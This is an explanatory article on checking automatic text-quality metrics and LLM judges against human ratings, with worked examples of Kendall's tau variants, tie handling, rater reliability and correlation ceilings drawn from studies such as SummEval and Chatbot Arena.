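# Checking automatic text metrics against human judgements: Kendall's tau, repeated runs and confidence intervals

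## What it means to check a metric against human judgement

An automatic text metric scores the quality of generated text without a person reading it. Researchers and companies use such metrics on machine translations, summaries, chatbot replies and most other generated text. The score stands in for a human rater's opinion, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence that the two agree. The usual evidence is a correlation between human and metric scores for the same texts, often calculated with Kendall's tau, a statistic from -1 to 1 that compares how the two sets of scores rank the texts.

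People turned to automatic scoring because human rating is slow and costly. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed what became the best-known metric for machine translation in *BLEU*. They pointed out that a human evaluation could take months, while developers needed to know from day to day whether a change had helped. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract details from 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025, and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them.

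### The kinds of metric

The oldest metrics count shared words. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU computes the fraction of those in a translation that also occur in professional translations of the same source. A simple count would give the output "the the the the the the the" a perfect single-word score, so BLEU counts a word no more often than it occurs in any one of the human translations. Against "The cat is on the mat", that output's single-word score is two out of seven. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers it if the output is too short. ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, mostly measures how much of the human-written summary appears in the output. Both metrics take little compute and give the same result every time, but they penalize good paraphrases.

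Embedding metrics such as BERTScore are designed to fix the paraphrase problem. A neural network converts the words of each text into lists of numbers, and the metric measures how close the lists are. But a sentence and its negation can have similar lists. Other metrics, such as BLEURT and COMET, are networks trained on past human ratings to predict the rating a new text would get.

The newest kind of metric is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts. G-Eval, for example, has one of OpenAI's GPT models score a summary for a named quality such as coherence. An LLM judge can work without a human-written text to compare against, but its scores shift with the wording of the prompt and can favour longer outputs. Yang and colleagues found LLM judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of papers in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51%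 to 43%. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, only 254 compared it with human ratings. Another 179 collected both kinds of score but reported no comparison. In about three quarters of those, the two kinds of score shared at least one criterion, so most of the data for a check was already available.

### Three kinds of validity

The vocabulary for such checks comes from psychology and educational testing. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating metrics automatically, uses three of its terms.

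Content validity is whether a metric covers everything that belongs to the quality in question. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the alternative as covering only a part that is easy to measure. Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted outside standard, which for text metrics is nearly always a set of human ratings or votes, called the human reference. Construct validity is the hardest to pin down, because it concerns whether the score captures the abstract quality behind the ratings. Evidence for it includes a score that moves with measures of the same quality and is independent of measures of different ones. Ryan and colleagues test it by damaging outputs on purpose to see whether the score drops, then rewording them harmlessly to see whether it stays the same.

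Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Measurement Without Validity* treats construct validity as the umbrella term and the other two as evidence for it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe correlation with human ratings as convergent validity, while Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, call the same calculation concurrent validity.

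A metric can do well on criterion validity and badly on construct validity. Xiao and colleagues ran 16 metrics on SummEval, a collection of news summaries from 17 systems that three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The version of G-Eval that prompts GPT-4 for a coherence score had a respectable tau of 0.65 with the expert coherence ratings, but its tau was 0.75 with both the fluency ratings and the relevance ratings. Since the coherence score tracks fluency and relevance more closely than coherence, it probably reflects some general impression of the summary.

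The experts may account for part of the overlap. Each expert's coherence and relevance ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, so the experts may not have kept those two qualities apart either. This does not explain the overlap for fluency, where the same comparison gave 0.59, 0.21 and 0.38. With only seventeen systems, a gap of 0.10 between two taus might not appear in a new sample, but G-Eval's scores for its four qualities also correlated with one another, often above 0.70. By contrast, SummaQA, an older metric based on question answering, responded only to consistency. Its correlation with the consistency ratings was slightly below G-Eval's, but Xiao and colleagues still judged it the more desirable measure of consistency.

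### The table of scores

Checking a metric against human judgement starts with a table of scores. An input is a source text or a request, a system is a program that responds to it, and an output is the resulting text. N inputs and J systems give N × J outputs, and each output needs a metric score and a human score. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) uses this setup. SummEval, for example, has 100 articles and 17 systems, hence 1,700 summaries. The small table below uses invented numbers. Each cell gives the metric's score, then the average human rating out of 5.

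| Input | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 0.62 / 4 | 0.55 / 3 | 0.40 / 2 |
| Article 2 | 0.48 / 3 | 0.51 / 4 | 0.45 / 3 |
| Article 3 | 0.70 / 5 | 0.58 / 3 | 0.52 / 4 |

The column averages are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.46 for the metric and 4.0, 3.3 and 3.0 for the raters. Both rank A first, B second and C third, so the two rankings agree perfectly. On Article 3 alone, however, the metric ranks B above C and the raters rank C above B. The same nine cells can therefore yield different correlations, depending on whether one compares the averages or the scores for individual articles.

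A run is one complete execution of the metric's procedure, including any training, automatic prompt tuning and random sampling of an LLM judge's answers. BLEU gives identical scores in every run on the same outputs, but an LLM judge may not. A baseline is an existing or simple metric that a new one has to beat.

A confidence interval shows how far off a figure could be. Suppose a metric reaches a tau of 0.40 on 100 articles. Another 100 articles would have given a somewhat different number, perhaps 0.34 or 0.45. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a single sample, by a method that would cover the true value in 95% of cases if people repeated the study many times. Repeating the study could mean using new articles, systems or raters, or only running the metric again on the same data, and the intervals for these can differ greatly in width. Ryan and colleagues, for example,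 report each tau with a 95% interval over five runs.

### Early evidence: BLEU and the weather forecasts

Papineni and colleagues checked BLEU on Chinese news stories. They compared five systems, counting as systems three commercial translation programs and two human translators, one of whom was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated 250 translations on a scale of 1 to 5. Across the five systems, BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

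Those figures helped to launch a field, but they rest on only five points. The three programs scored between 0.05 and 0.09 on BLEU and the two human translators 0.19 and 0.26, so much of the correlation reflects how easy it was at the time to tell human from machine translation. BLEU also ranked the two closest programs in the same order as the judges did, though the English speakers rated them only 0.11 apart on the five-point scale. The correlations were reported without confidence intervals. Fisher's transformation, a textbook approximation that is rough for so few points, gives about 0.85 to 1.00 for the first and 0.51 to 1.00 for the second.

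Papineni and colleagues asked whether the best program would still be ahead of the second best on another 500 sentences. They split their test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences, calculated BLEU on each, and found a paired t-statistic of 3.4, where 1.7 was enough for significance. This tests the stability of the BLEU scores but not of their agreement with human judges.

A larger check, *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003), compared 124 human evaluations with scores from BLEU and from NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rarer word sequences more weight. Both metrics closely paralleled the human scores when the dataset stayed the same or was large enough.

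Translation was a favourable case, as Reiter and Belz (2009) showed in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, using computer-written wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In their first study, nine experienced forecast readers and 21 other people gave each text a single score. No metric correlated significantly with either group's scores. The set-up seems to have been at fault, because the reference texts were rewrites of the forecasters' originals and the metrics therefore scored those originals far above everything else. When Reiter and Belz excluded the originals, NIST correlated at 0.84 with the experts' scores and 0.89 with the others', though they noted that they had done this analysis after the fact.

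The first study's table of scores was also incomplete, because experts rated only a random selection of texts. One generous expert, whose scores averaged 4.17 against a group mean of 3.06, rated four texts from one leading system and one from its nearest rival. In the second study, each of 14 new experts rated the same number of texts from every system and scored clarity and accuracy separately.

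Across six programs and the human forecasts, the metrics' correlations with clarity ranged from 0.40 for one version of ROUGE to 0.70 for NIST. Their correlations with accuracy were all negative, from -0.09 to -0.38, depending on the metric and on whether the human forecasts were included. Experts ranked one program, which filled in templates using simple rules, second for accuracy, but it came last on every metric. Accuracy arguably mattered more than clarity. In an earlier study of the same forecasts, when readers found one text clearer and the other more accurate, they preferred the accurate one overall in 55% of cases and the clear one in 18%.

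The baseline, string-edit distance, only counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. When all the texts conveyed the same content, it also correlated well with clarity, at 0.97, against 0.96 for NIST and 0.86 for BLEU.

Reiter and Belz had at most seven systems, which gave them little statistical power. They used lenient one-tailed tests with no correction for trying several metrics, and said that none of their correlations would pass a strict test, though they believed the effects were real. They also compared checking a metric to how psychologists validate a test against a criterion, and to how doctors who use a blood test for HIV in place of death rates need evidence that the blood test predicts death rates.

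### MetricEval

Xiao and colleagues turned this borrowing into a framework, MetricEval, which has two questions about reliability and two about validity. Reliability comes first because noise limits everything else. In classical test theory an observed score X is a true score T plus a random error E, and reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

reliability = 1 − (variance of E / variance of X)

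A metric is stable if scoring the same outputs twice gives the same result, and consistent if different parts of the test set give similar results. Several metrics based on language models scored below 0.9 on stability, the usual threshold for a good test. The remedy is to average several runs. ROUGE counted over longer word sequences was less consistent, so it needs more test inputs.

Validity divides into agreement with a criterion and construct validity. Reliability limits validity, because the Pearson correlation between a metric and human ratings cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the metric's reliability is 0.8 and the ratings' is 0.9, the correlation can be at most √0.72, or about 0.85, even if the metric measures exactly the right thing.

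The same arithmetic shows how large a difference between systems must be to deserve attention. For METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also matches synonyms, Xiao and colleagues calculated a measurement error of 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), about 0.07 on their normalised scale, and advised readers to disregard smaller gaps between systems. This threshold is lenient because both scores in a comparison carry error, and if the errors are independent, the error in the difference is nearer 0.10.

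### How unevenly metrics get checked

Two decades of such checks have not produced comparable results. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) collected the evidence that accompanied each well-known metric when it first appeared. A selection of that evidence, including two LLM judges (Prometheus and length-controlled AlpacaEval), shows how much it varies.

| Metric | Texts in the first check | Correlation used | What one data point was |
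|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (2002) | Chinese–English translation | Pearson | a system |
| ROUGE (2004) | summaries | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall | a system |
| BERTScore (2020) | translation, captions, paraphrases | Pearson, Kendall | a system or a single output |
| Prometheus (2023) | long-form answers | Pearson | a single output |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (2023) | chatbot answers | Spearman | a system |

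Nearly all of these first checks reported good agreement, but their figures can't be compared with one another. Later checks often conflict. One group found the single-word version of ROUGE the weakest of the ROUGE metrics on news summaries, while another found it the best on a different dataset. Results also depend on the quality of the systems tested and the expertise of the raters. LLM judges have tended to agree with people better than older metrics do, but Oliva and colleagues report that the judges' correlations with human ratings are still low to moderate and vary considerably by method. RAGAS, a popular toolkit for scoring systems that answer from retrieved documents, was originally validated with two human annotators.

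The review gathers published results without recomputing them on common data, so it cannot show which metric is best. It also claims more than some of its sources support. For example, it cites Coughlin for the claim that word-overlap metrics have struggled to match human judgement since their introduction, but that study found close agreement under the right conditions. The review's argument about method is stronger, because the original papers clearly differ in task, correlation coefficient and what they count as a data point.

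A check that other people can compare with their own has to show how strongly the metric's scores agree with the human ones, how much that figure might change with different test data or another run, and whether the agreement is stronger than the baselines' on the same items.

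## Choosing the human judgements to compare with

A metric's agreement with human judgements depends on who the raters are and what they are asked. Researchers may use experts or crowdworkers, who are hired online for short tasks. The raters may score each output on a scale or choose the better of two. Each output may have one rater or several, and with several the researcher has to decide whether to average their answers. These choices can change the correlation more than switching metrics would.

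### Experts and crowdworkers

Three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same SummEval summaries for four qualities, from 1 to 5. Fabbri and colleagues, who created SummEval, reported in 2021 that the two groups' average scores had almost no correlation, and they used the experts' scores from then on.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, asked what this split does to the apparent quality of an LLM judge. SummEval circulates in two versions, and Narayanan used the one with 16 systems and 1,600 summaries. The judges were six sizes of one open model, Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of letting the model write out a rating, Narayanan read off the probability it assigned to each answer from 1 to 5 and took the weighted average, so random sampling played no part. The correlations are Pearson's, which measure how nearly two sets of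 scores fall on a straight line. For the largest judge, to two decimal places, they were:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

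The same scores appear to agree reasonably well with one panel and hardly at all with the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero on all four qualities.

A weak judge does not seem to explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings, since the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. From the smallest judge model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. On relevance, they agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did.

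Narayanan ruled out two further explanations. Length correlated with the crowdworkers' ratings at 0.09 or less, so they were not simply rewarding long summaries. SummEval had suggested that crowdworkers let one overall impression influence all four scores. If that were the full explanation, their overall scores should have followed the experts' overall scores, but the two correlated at only 0.07.

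The cause of the split is still unknown. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, anonymously. The panels therefore differed in both expertise and procedure. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work, because these had passed a screening, were native English speakers and earned an average of $12 an hour. The results do not prove the experts right either, and they come from one dataset, one model family and one prompt. Narayanan looked for other data on which to repeat the test and, among 13 collections, found only SummEval suitable for comparing panels on individual outputs. Most of the others lack two identifiable groups of raters who judged the same items.

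Narayanan cites a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues in which professional translators re-rated machine translation competition entries that crowdworkers had already scored. The two groups ranked the systems quite differently, and embedding-based metrics could match the professionals' rankings more closely than the crowdworkers' scores did.

### What the ratings vary with

Narayanan located the problem by calculating how much of the variation in a panel's ratings lies between systems. The statistic is η² (eta squared):

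η² = sum of (group average − overall average)² / sum of (score − overall average)²

Both sums run over all the outputs. A value of 1 means that a score depends entirely on the group, and 0 means that all the groups have the same average.

For example, the human ratings in the previous section's invented table of three articles and three systems have an overall average of 3.44 and a total squared deviation of 6.22. Replacing each rating with its system's average leaves a squared deviation of 1.56, so η² for systems is 1.56 / 6.22, or 0.25. Random ratings would also give an η² of 0.25 on average, since (3 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.25. Nine ratings are too few to tell whether these raters distinguish between the systems at all.

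With 1,600 summaries the chance level is far lower, and the contrast between the panels is plain.

| Scores | η² by system | η² by article |
|---|---|---|
| Largest judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowdworkers' ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarized it. A researcher can learn almost nothing from such ratings about how summarizers compare, whatever the metric. The problem is worst for a system-level correlation, which compares the systems' average scores.

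η² takes a few lines of code and needs no new data, but a good value isn't sufficient. Systems differ in how long their summaries are, with an η² of 0.34 for (log) length, so a panel that cared only about length would pass easily. The check also assumes that the purpose is to compare systems. Someone who wants to catch individual bad summaries needs ratings that separate outputs from the same system.

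### How many raters, and the ceiling on correlation

If raters agree on what they are judging, more of them make a better reference because their individual errors partly cancel. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that is not error, puts a number on this. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same outputs estimates the reliability of a single rater, R₁. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

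R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

For the SummEval experts' coherence ratings, Narayanan estimated R₁ at 0.559. Three experts therefore have a reliability of (3 × 0.559) / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 1.677 / 2.118, or 0.792.

This limits how well any metric can do. The previous section gave the highest possible Pearson correlation as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A metric without any error has a reliability of 1, so its limit is the square root of the ratings' reliability, √0.792, or 0.89. Even a metric that matched the experts' shared view exactly could not be expected to score higher, because the average of three ratings still contains some error. By the same formula, the limit would be 0.75 with one expert, 0.85 with two, 0.93 with five and 0.96 with ten, so most of the gain comes from the first few raters.

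Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the ceiling in a form that also works when some outputs have more ratings than others, or more disagreement. For each output, take the variance of its individual ratings and divide by the number of ratings, which estimates the error left in its average. Then:

ceiling = √(1 − mean error variance / variance of the outputs' average ratings)

If the average ratings have a variance of 0.50 and the mean error variance is 0.10, the ceiling is √0.8, or about 0.89. Cumlin recommends at least 50 outputs with three ratings each. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent limit and notes that a metric already close to this limit probably has little room for real improvement.

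The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels that rate the same items. Cumlin tested this on four existing datasets (two of speech, one of films and one of music) by splitting each dataset's raters into halves, calculating the squared ceiling from one half and comparing it with the correlation between the halves. The two values were within 0.01 of each other for three datasets (0.798 and 0.801, 0.734 and 0.728, 0.499 and 0.502), but further apart for the fourth (0.258 and 0.297).

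Both calculations assume that raters make their errors independently, but SummEval's experts had seen one another's scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Some of that rise may be conformity, in which case 0.89 is too high a ceiling for experts who work alone. That ceiling is also for Pearson's correlation, not Kendall's tau. If the metric and the ratings jointly followed a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.89 would correspond to a tau of only about 0.70, so a tau of 0.60 may be much closer to the maximum than a comparison with 0.89 suggests.

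### Correcting for rater noise

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be with a very large panel of the same kind. For the judge and the experts on coherence, this gives 0.568 / 0.890, or 0.64. The correction is useful when comparing results from datasets with different amounts of noise. Cumlin applied the ceiling to DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. Its correlation with listeners was 0.87 on a whole test set, where the ceiling was 0.95, but only 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.92 for the whole set and 0.56 for the distorted recordings, so listeners' lower agreement about the distorted recordings explains only part of the drop.

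No such correction helps if the reference measures something else. SummEval's five crowdworkers had a reliability of 0.83 for coherence and a ceiling of 0.91, slightly above the experts' ceiling because there were more crowdworkers. The judge's corrected correlation with the crowdworkers is 0.030 / 0.911, or 0.033. Both panels would pass any ordinary test of reliability, but reliability measures only how much raters agree with one another, even if they agree because they share a bias.

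### When the raters disagree

Even with a single panel of raters, the comparison can make a metric look better than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped items by how much the human raters agreed, then calculated the judge's agreement with the raters separately for each group. In one of their datasets, MNLI, each item has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from another. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3, and the figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

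| MNLI items (matched set) | Share of items | Among people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge does better than a person only on items that people disagreed about. On items where all five people agreed, it gave a different answer 11% of the time, even though the top row suggests that it is as good as a person.

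In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues showed that random labels can appear to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other when enough items are disputed. They gave each item two artificial human labels and one random label. When the two human labels differ, the random label matches either one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

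Sorting also has a drawback. Agreement among people is 1.00 in the unanimous group because the researchers selected the group for it, and a sixth person would also score below that. This problem does not affect the 11% figure or a comparison between two judges within the same group. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same distortion for code summaries and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to changes). When raters disagreed, a single pooled label often made LLM judges appear to match or surpass people.

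Disagreement among human raters can also change which automatic judge looks best. On SummEval, Elangovan and colleagues looked at the 19% of summaries that three experts had each rated differently for relevance. Compared with the median expert rating, Mistral Large had a tau of 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 3 had 0.35. Compared with a single expert, the order reversed, with Mistral Large at 0.17 and Claude Sonnet 3 at 0.20. The gaps between the two judges are small, but many datasets have only one rating per item, which makes it impossible to tell disputed items from clear ones.

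The averaging method also matters. Across all the summaries, using means instead of medians for both the experts and the judges raised Spearman's correlation, another rank correlation, by 0.04 to 0.09, probably because medians of 1-to-5 ratings take few distinct values and so produce many ties.

### Comparing the metric with one rater

Averaging makes sense when raters hold roughly the same view and differ by accident. When they really disagree, the average may match nobody's view. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) argues that the usual practice of scoring against a majority vote is not justified in such cases. It proposes scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the results. It also defines rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgement does as well as the automatic one.

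Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, tested GPT-5 as a judge of how well an advertisement fits at a given point in a chatbot's answer. Thirty-six participants rated 310 combinations of position and product type from 1 to 5, and GPT-5's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with their average rating. They also compared each participant with the average of the others, and GPT-5 did better than 29 of the 36.

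To find the rater equivalence, Xu and colleagues drew small random groups of participants and correlated each group's average rating with the average of everyone outside the group. GPT-5 did about as well as a group of two. A judge can beat four fifths of individuals and still only match the average of two, because averaging even two people's ratings removes much of their individual error. If those errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of roughly 0.53 for one participant and 0.81 for five, so replacing a panel of five with this judge would lower the correlation considerably. Averaging several LLM judges brought only modest gains, which the researchers think may be because the models' errors are less independent than people's. The participants were highly educated people in China, and the answers came from only seven prompts, so the equivalence to two raters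 may not hold elsewhere.

Beating a typical individual is thus a low standard when individuals are noisy. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) formalizes the comparison by leaving out one rater at a time and comparing how well the judge and that rater agree with the remaining raters. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports such a test on 50 pairs of arguments with 288 participants. The judge did at least as well as the excluded person 84% of the time, but matched the majority's choice on only 72% of pairs.

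In Narayanan's data, the gap between an LLM judge and a human expert depends on the quality being rated. On relevance, the largest Qwen judge had a correlation of 0.594 with the expert average, and one expert had a correlation of 0.595 with the average of the other two. On consistency, the judge's correlation was 0.605 and one expert's was 0.934. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because it was compared with an average of three experts rather than two.

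### Votes

Ratings give each output a number, which suits a rank correlation, while votes record only which of two outputs someone preferred. The largest public source of votes is the website Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't sway it. However, visitors write their own prompts, and most comparisons get a single vote.

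*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the public site Chatbot Arena and a controlled alternative, MT-Bench. For MT-Bench, 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the same 80 questions and cast about 3,000 votes. A sample of similar size from Chatbot Arena came from 2,114 IP addresses. MT-Bench is narrow, but some of its comparisons have several votes, so they show how often people agree.

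Having only one vote per comparison limits how well even a perfect metric can score. Suppose that 70% of visitors would prefer answer A to answer B. A metric that always picks A matches the majority preference, but it agrees with a randomly chosen vote only 70% of the time. Two random visitors agree with each other only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If a metric often disagrees with the votes, one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell whether the metric is poor, the answers are close, or visitors want different things.

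Adding more LLM judges may not solve this. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that changing the LLM judge can reorder the systems, but the judges' mistakes also overlap. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), tested nine leading models from seven families on items with 100 human labels each and estimated that together they gave as much information as about two independent votes. If such a panel is unanimous and a visitor disagrees, the panel's agreement is much weaker evidence against the visitor than nine independent votes would be.

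Arena, the organization that now runs the site, trained a model on millions of votes, and that model predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models did. This suggests that some of the disagreement between voters and LLM judges reflects consistent preferences, because random voting errors can't be predicted. These preferences aren't necessarily for better answers, since a model trained on votes will also learn any superficial tastes that voters share.

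Careless votes matter when systems are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) showed that removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes could change which model came first. MT-Bench, which uses expert annotators, was less sensitive. According to MIT's article on the study, changing its leader required removing 83 of 2,575 evaluations, about 3%. Many of the influential public votes looked like mistakes, where the visitor had chosen the clearly worse answer. Anyone who uses single votes as the human reference can measure this noise by asking several people to judge a sample of the same pairs.

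## Computing Kendall's tau, and what ties do to it

Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall published in 1938, compares outputs in pairs and uses only which one scored higher, not by how much. This makes it easy to interpret unless two outputs get the same score. There are several ways of handling such ties, and they can give quite different results on the same data.

### Concordant and discordant pairs

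Tau is based on every pair of outputs. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters score the same output higher, and discordant if they rank the two in opposite orders. If the metric or the raters give both outputs the same score, the pair is a tie. With n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six outputs make 15 pairs and 100 outputs make 4,950.

Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

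If p is the share of pairs that the metric orders as the raters do, the share it orders the opposite way is 1 − p. Tau is the difference between the two shares:

tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + tau) / 2

A tau of 0.40 means that the metric orders 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. An increase of 0.02 in tau means one more correct pair in every hundred.

### The same example four ways

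Six outputs have these invented scores:

| Output | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.90 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 |
| C | 4 | 0.80 |
| D | 3 | 0.75 |
| E | 2 | 0.40 |
| F | 1 | 0.50 |

The grid below compares each output with those after it. A plus marks a concordant pair and a minus a discordant one.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | + |
| B | | tie | − | + | + |
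| C | | | + | + | + |
| D | | | | + | + |
| E | | | | | − |

There are 12 concordant pairs, 2 discordant pairs and 1 tie. The metric ranks D above B and F above E, the reverse of the raters' order. The raters gave B and C the same score, while the metric scored C higher.

All the versions of tau start from the same difference, 12 − 2 = 10, and divide it by different things.

| Version | Calculation | Result |
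|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 10 / 15 | 0.667 |
| tau-b | 10 / √(14 × 15) | 0.690 |
| tau-c | (2 × 5 × 10) / (6² × 4) | 0.694 |
| Ties dropped | 10 / 14 | 0.714 |

Tau-a divides by the number of all pairs, so every tie pulls it towards zero. Tau-b divides by the square root of 14 × 15, where 14 is the number of pairs that the raters did not tie and 15 is the number that the metric did not tie. Tau-c, which is meant for scores with different numbers of levels, is 2m × (concordant − discordant) / (n² × (m − 1)), where n is the number of outputs and m is the number of distinct values on whichever side has fewer. Here the raters used five values and the metric six, so m is 5. The version that drops ties, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, divides by the number of concordant and discordant pairs alone.

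The formula p = (1 + tau) / 2 still works for gamma. It gives 1.714 / 2 = 0.857, the share of untied pairs that the metric got right (12 out of 14). With tau-a it gives 0.833, which counts the tie as half right. Tau-b and tau-c can't be interpreted this simply.

A single tie in fifteen pairs has produced a spread of almost 0.05 between versions of tau, as large as many of the improvements that papers report. Some papers nevertheless don't say which version they used. Tau-b is the most common software default, including in the Python library SciPy. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) pointed out in *Ties Matter* that even WMT, the annual machine translation conference that has tested metrics against human ratings for well over a decade, has not kept to one version.

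### Why thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels cap tau-b

Ties are much more common when the human reference has few possible values. Suppose users gave 20 outputs a thumbs-up and 20 a thumbs-down, and a metric without ties separates the two groups perfectly, scoring every thumbs-up output above every thumbs-down output.

Forty outputs make 780 pairs. Of these, 20 × 20 = 400 contain one output from each group, and all 400 are concordant. The other 380 are ties on the human side. Tau-b is therefore:

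400 / √(400 × 780) = 0.716

The metric ranked no pair in the wrong order, but it gave different scores to outputs that the users had rated equally, which lowers tau-b. Tau-a would be lower still, at 400 / 780 = 0.513, while tau-c and gamma would both be 1.

For any metric without ties, the highest possible tau-b is the square root of the share of pairs that the human reference separates. It depends on how many levels the ratings have and how evenly raters use them:

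| Human labels for 40 outputs | Highest tau-b for a metric without ties |
|---|---|
| 2 levels, 20 outputs each | 0.716 |
| 2 levels, 36 and 4 outputs | 0.430 |
| 5 levels, 8 outputs each | 0.906 |
| 10 levels, 4 outputs each | 0.961 |

Lopsided labels are common because users of a good product mostly click thumbs-up. With such labels, a tau-b of 0.40 would be close to the maximum possible, but on ten-level ratings it would be mediocre. This cap applies even if every label is correct, so it is separate from the limit that noisy raters impose.

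If a metric has no ties, dividing tau-b by its cap removes the effect and gives gamma. In the six-output example, the cap is √(14/15) = 0.966, so gamma is 0.690 / 0.966 = 0.714. For such a metric, when the labels are thumbs-up and thumbs-down, (1 + gamma) / 2 is the probability that a random thumbs-up output scores higher than a random thumbs-down one. This probability is the area under the ROC curve, which is usually clearer to report for binary labels than any version of tau.

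### How a metric can gain from ties

The cap applies only to metrics without ties. A metric with only two values, "up" and "down", that matched the users every time would reach a tau-b of 1. It would score far higher than the metric capped at 0.716, even though it could not order outputs within a group and so would contain less information.

The same thing can happen with more detailed ratings. Suppose the metric's scores in the six-output example are rounded to three levels, so that A gets 3, B, C and D get 2, and E and F get 1. LLM judges often produce scores like these because they answer on a short scale of whole numbers. The rounding creates four ties in the metric's scores. The tie between B and C matches the raters' own. The ties between B and D and between E and F remove pairs that the metric had ordered wrongly, and the tie between C and D removes a pair that it had ordered correctly.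 That leaves 11 concordant pairs and no discordant ones.

| Measure | Original scores | Rounded to three levels |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| tau-b | 0.690 | 0.886 |
| tau-c | 0.694 | 0.917 |
| Ties dropped | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 0.800 | 0.800 |

All four versions of tau improve, and gamma becomes perfect, although the metric now ties two pairs that it used to order wrongly and one that it used to order correctly. Gamma is the easiest to exploit, because a metric could tie all but the most obvious pairs and still score 1.

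The last row is the remedy that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed. It counts a pair as correct if the metric and the raters order it the same way, or if both call it a tie, and divides by the number of all pairs:

tie-aware accuracy = (concordant pairs + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

Before rounding, the metric has 12 correct pairs out of 15. After rounding, it has 11 concordant pairs and one correct tie, which is again 12 out of 15. A tie in the metric now counts as correct only if the raters also tied that pair.

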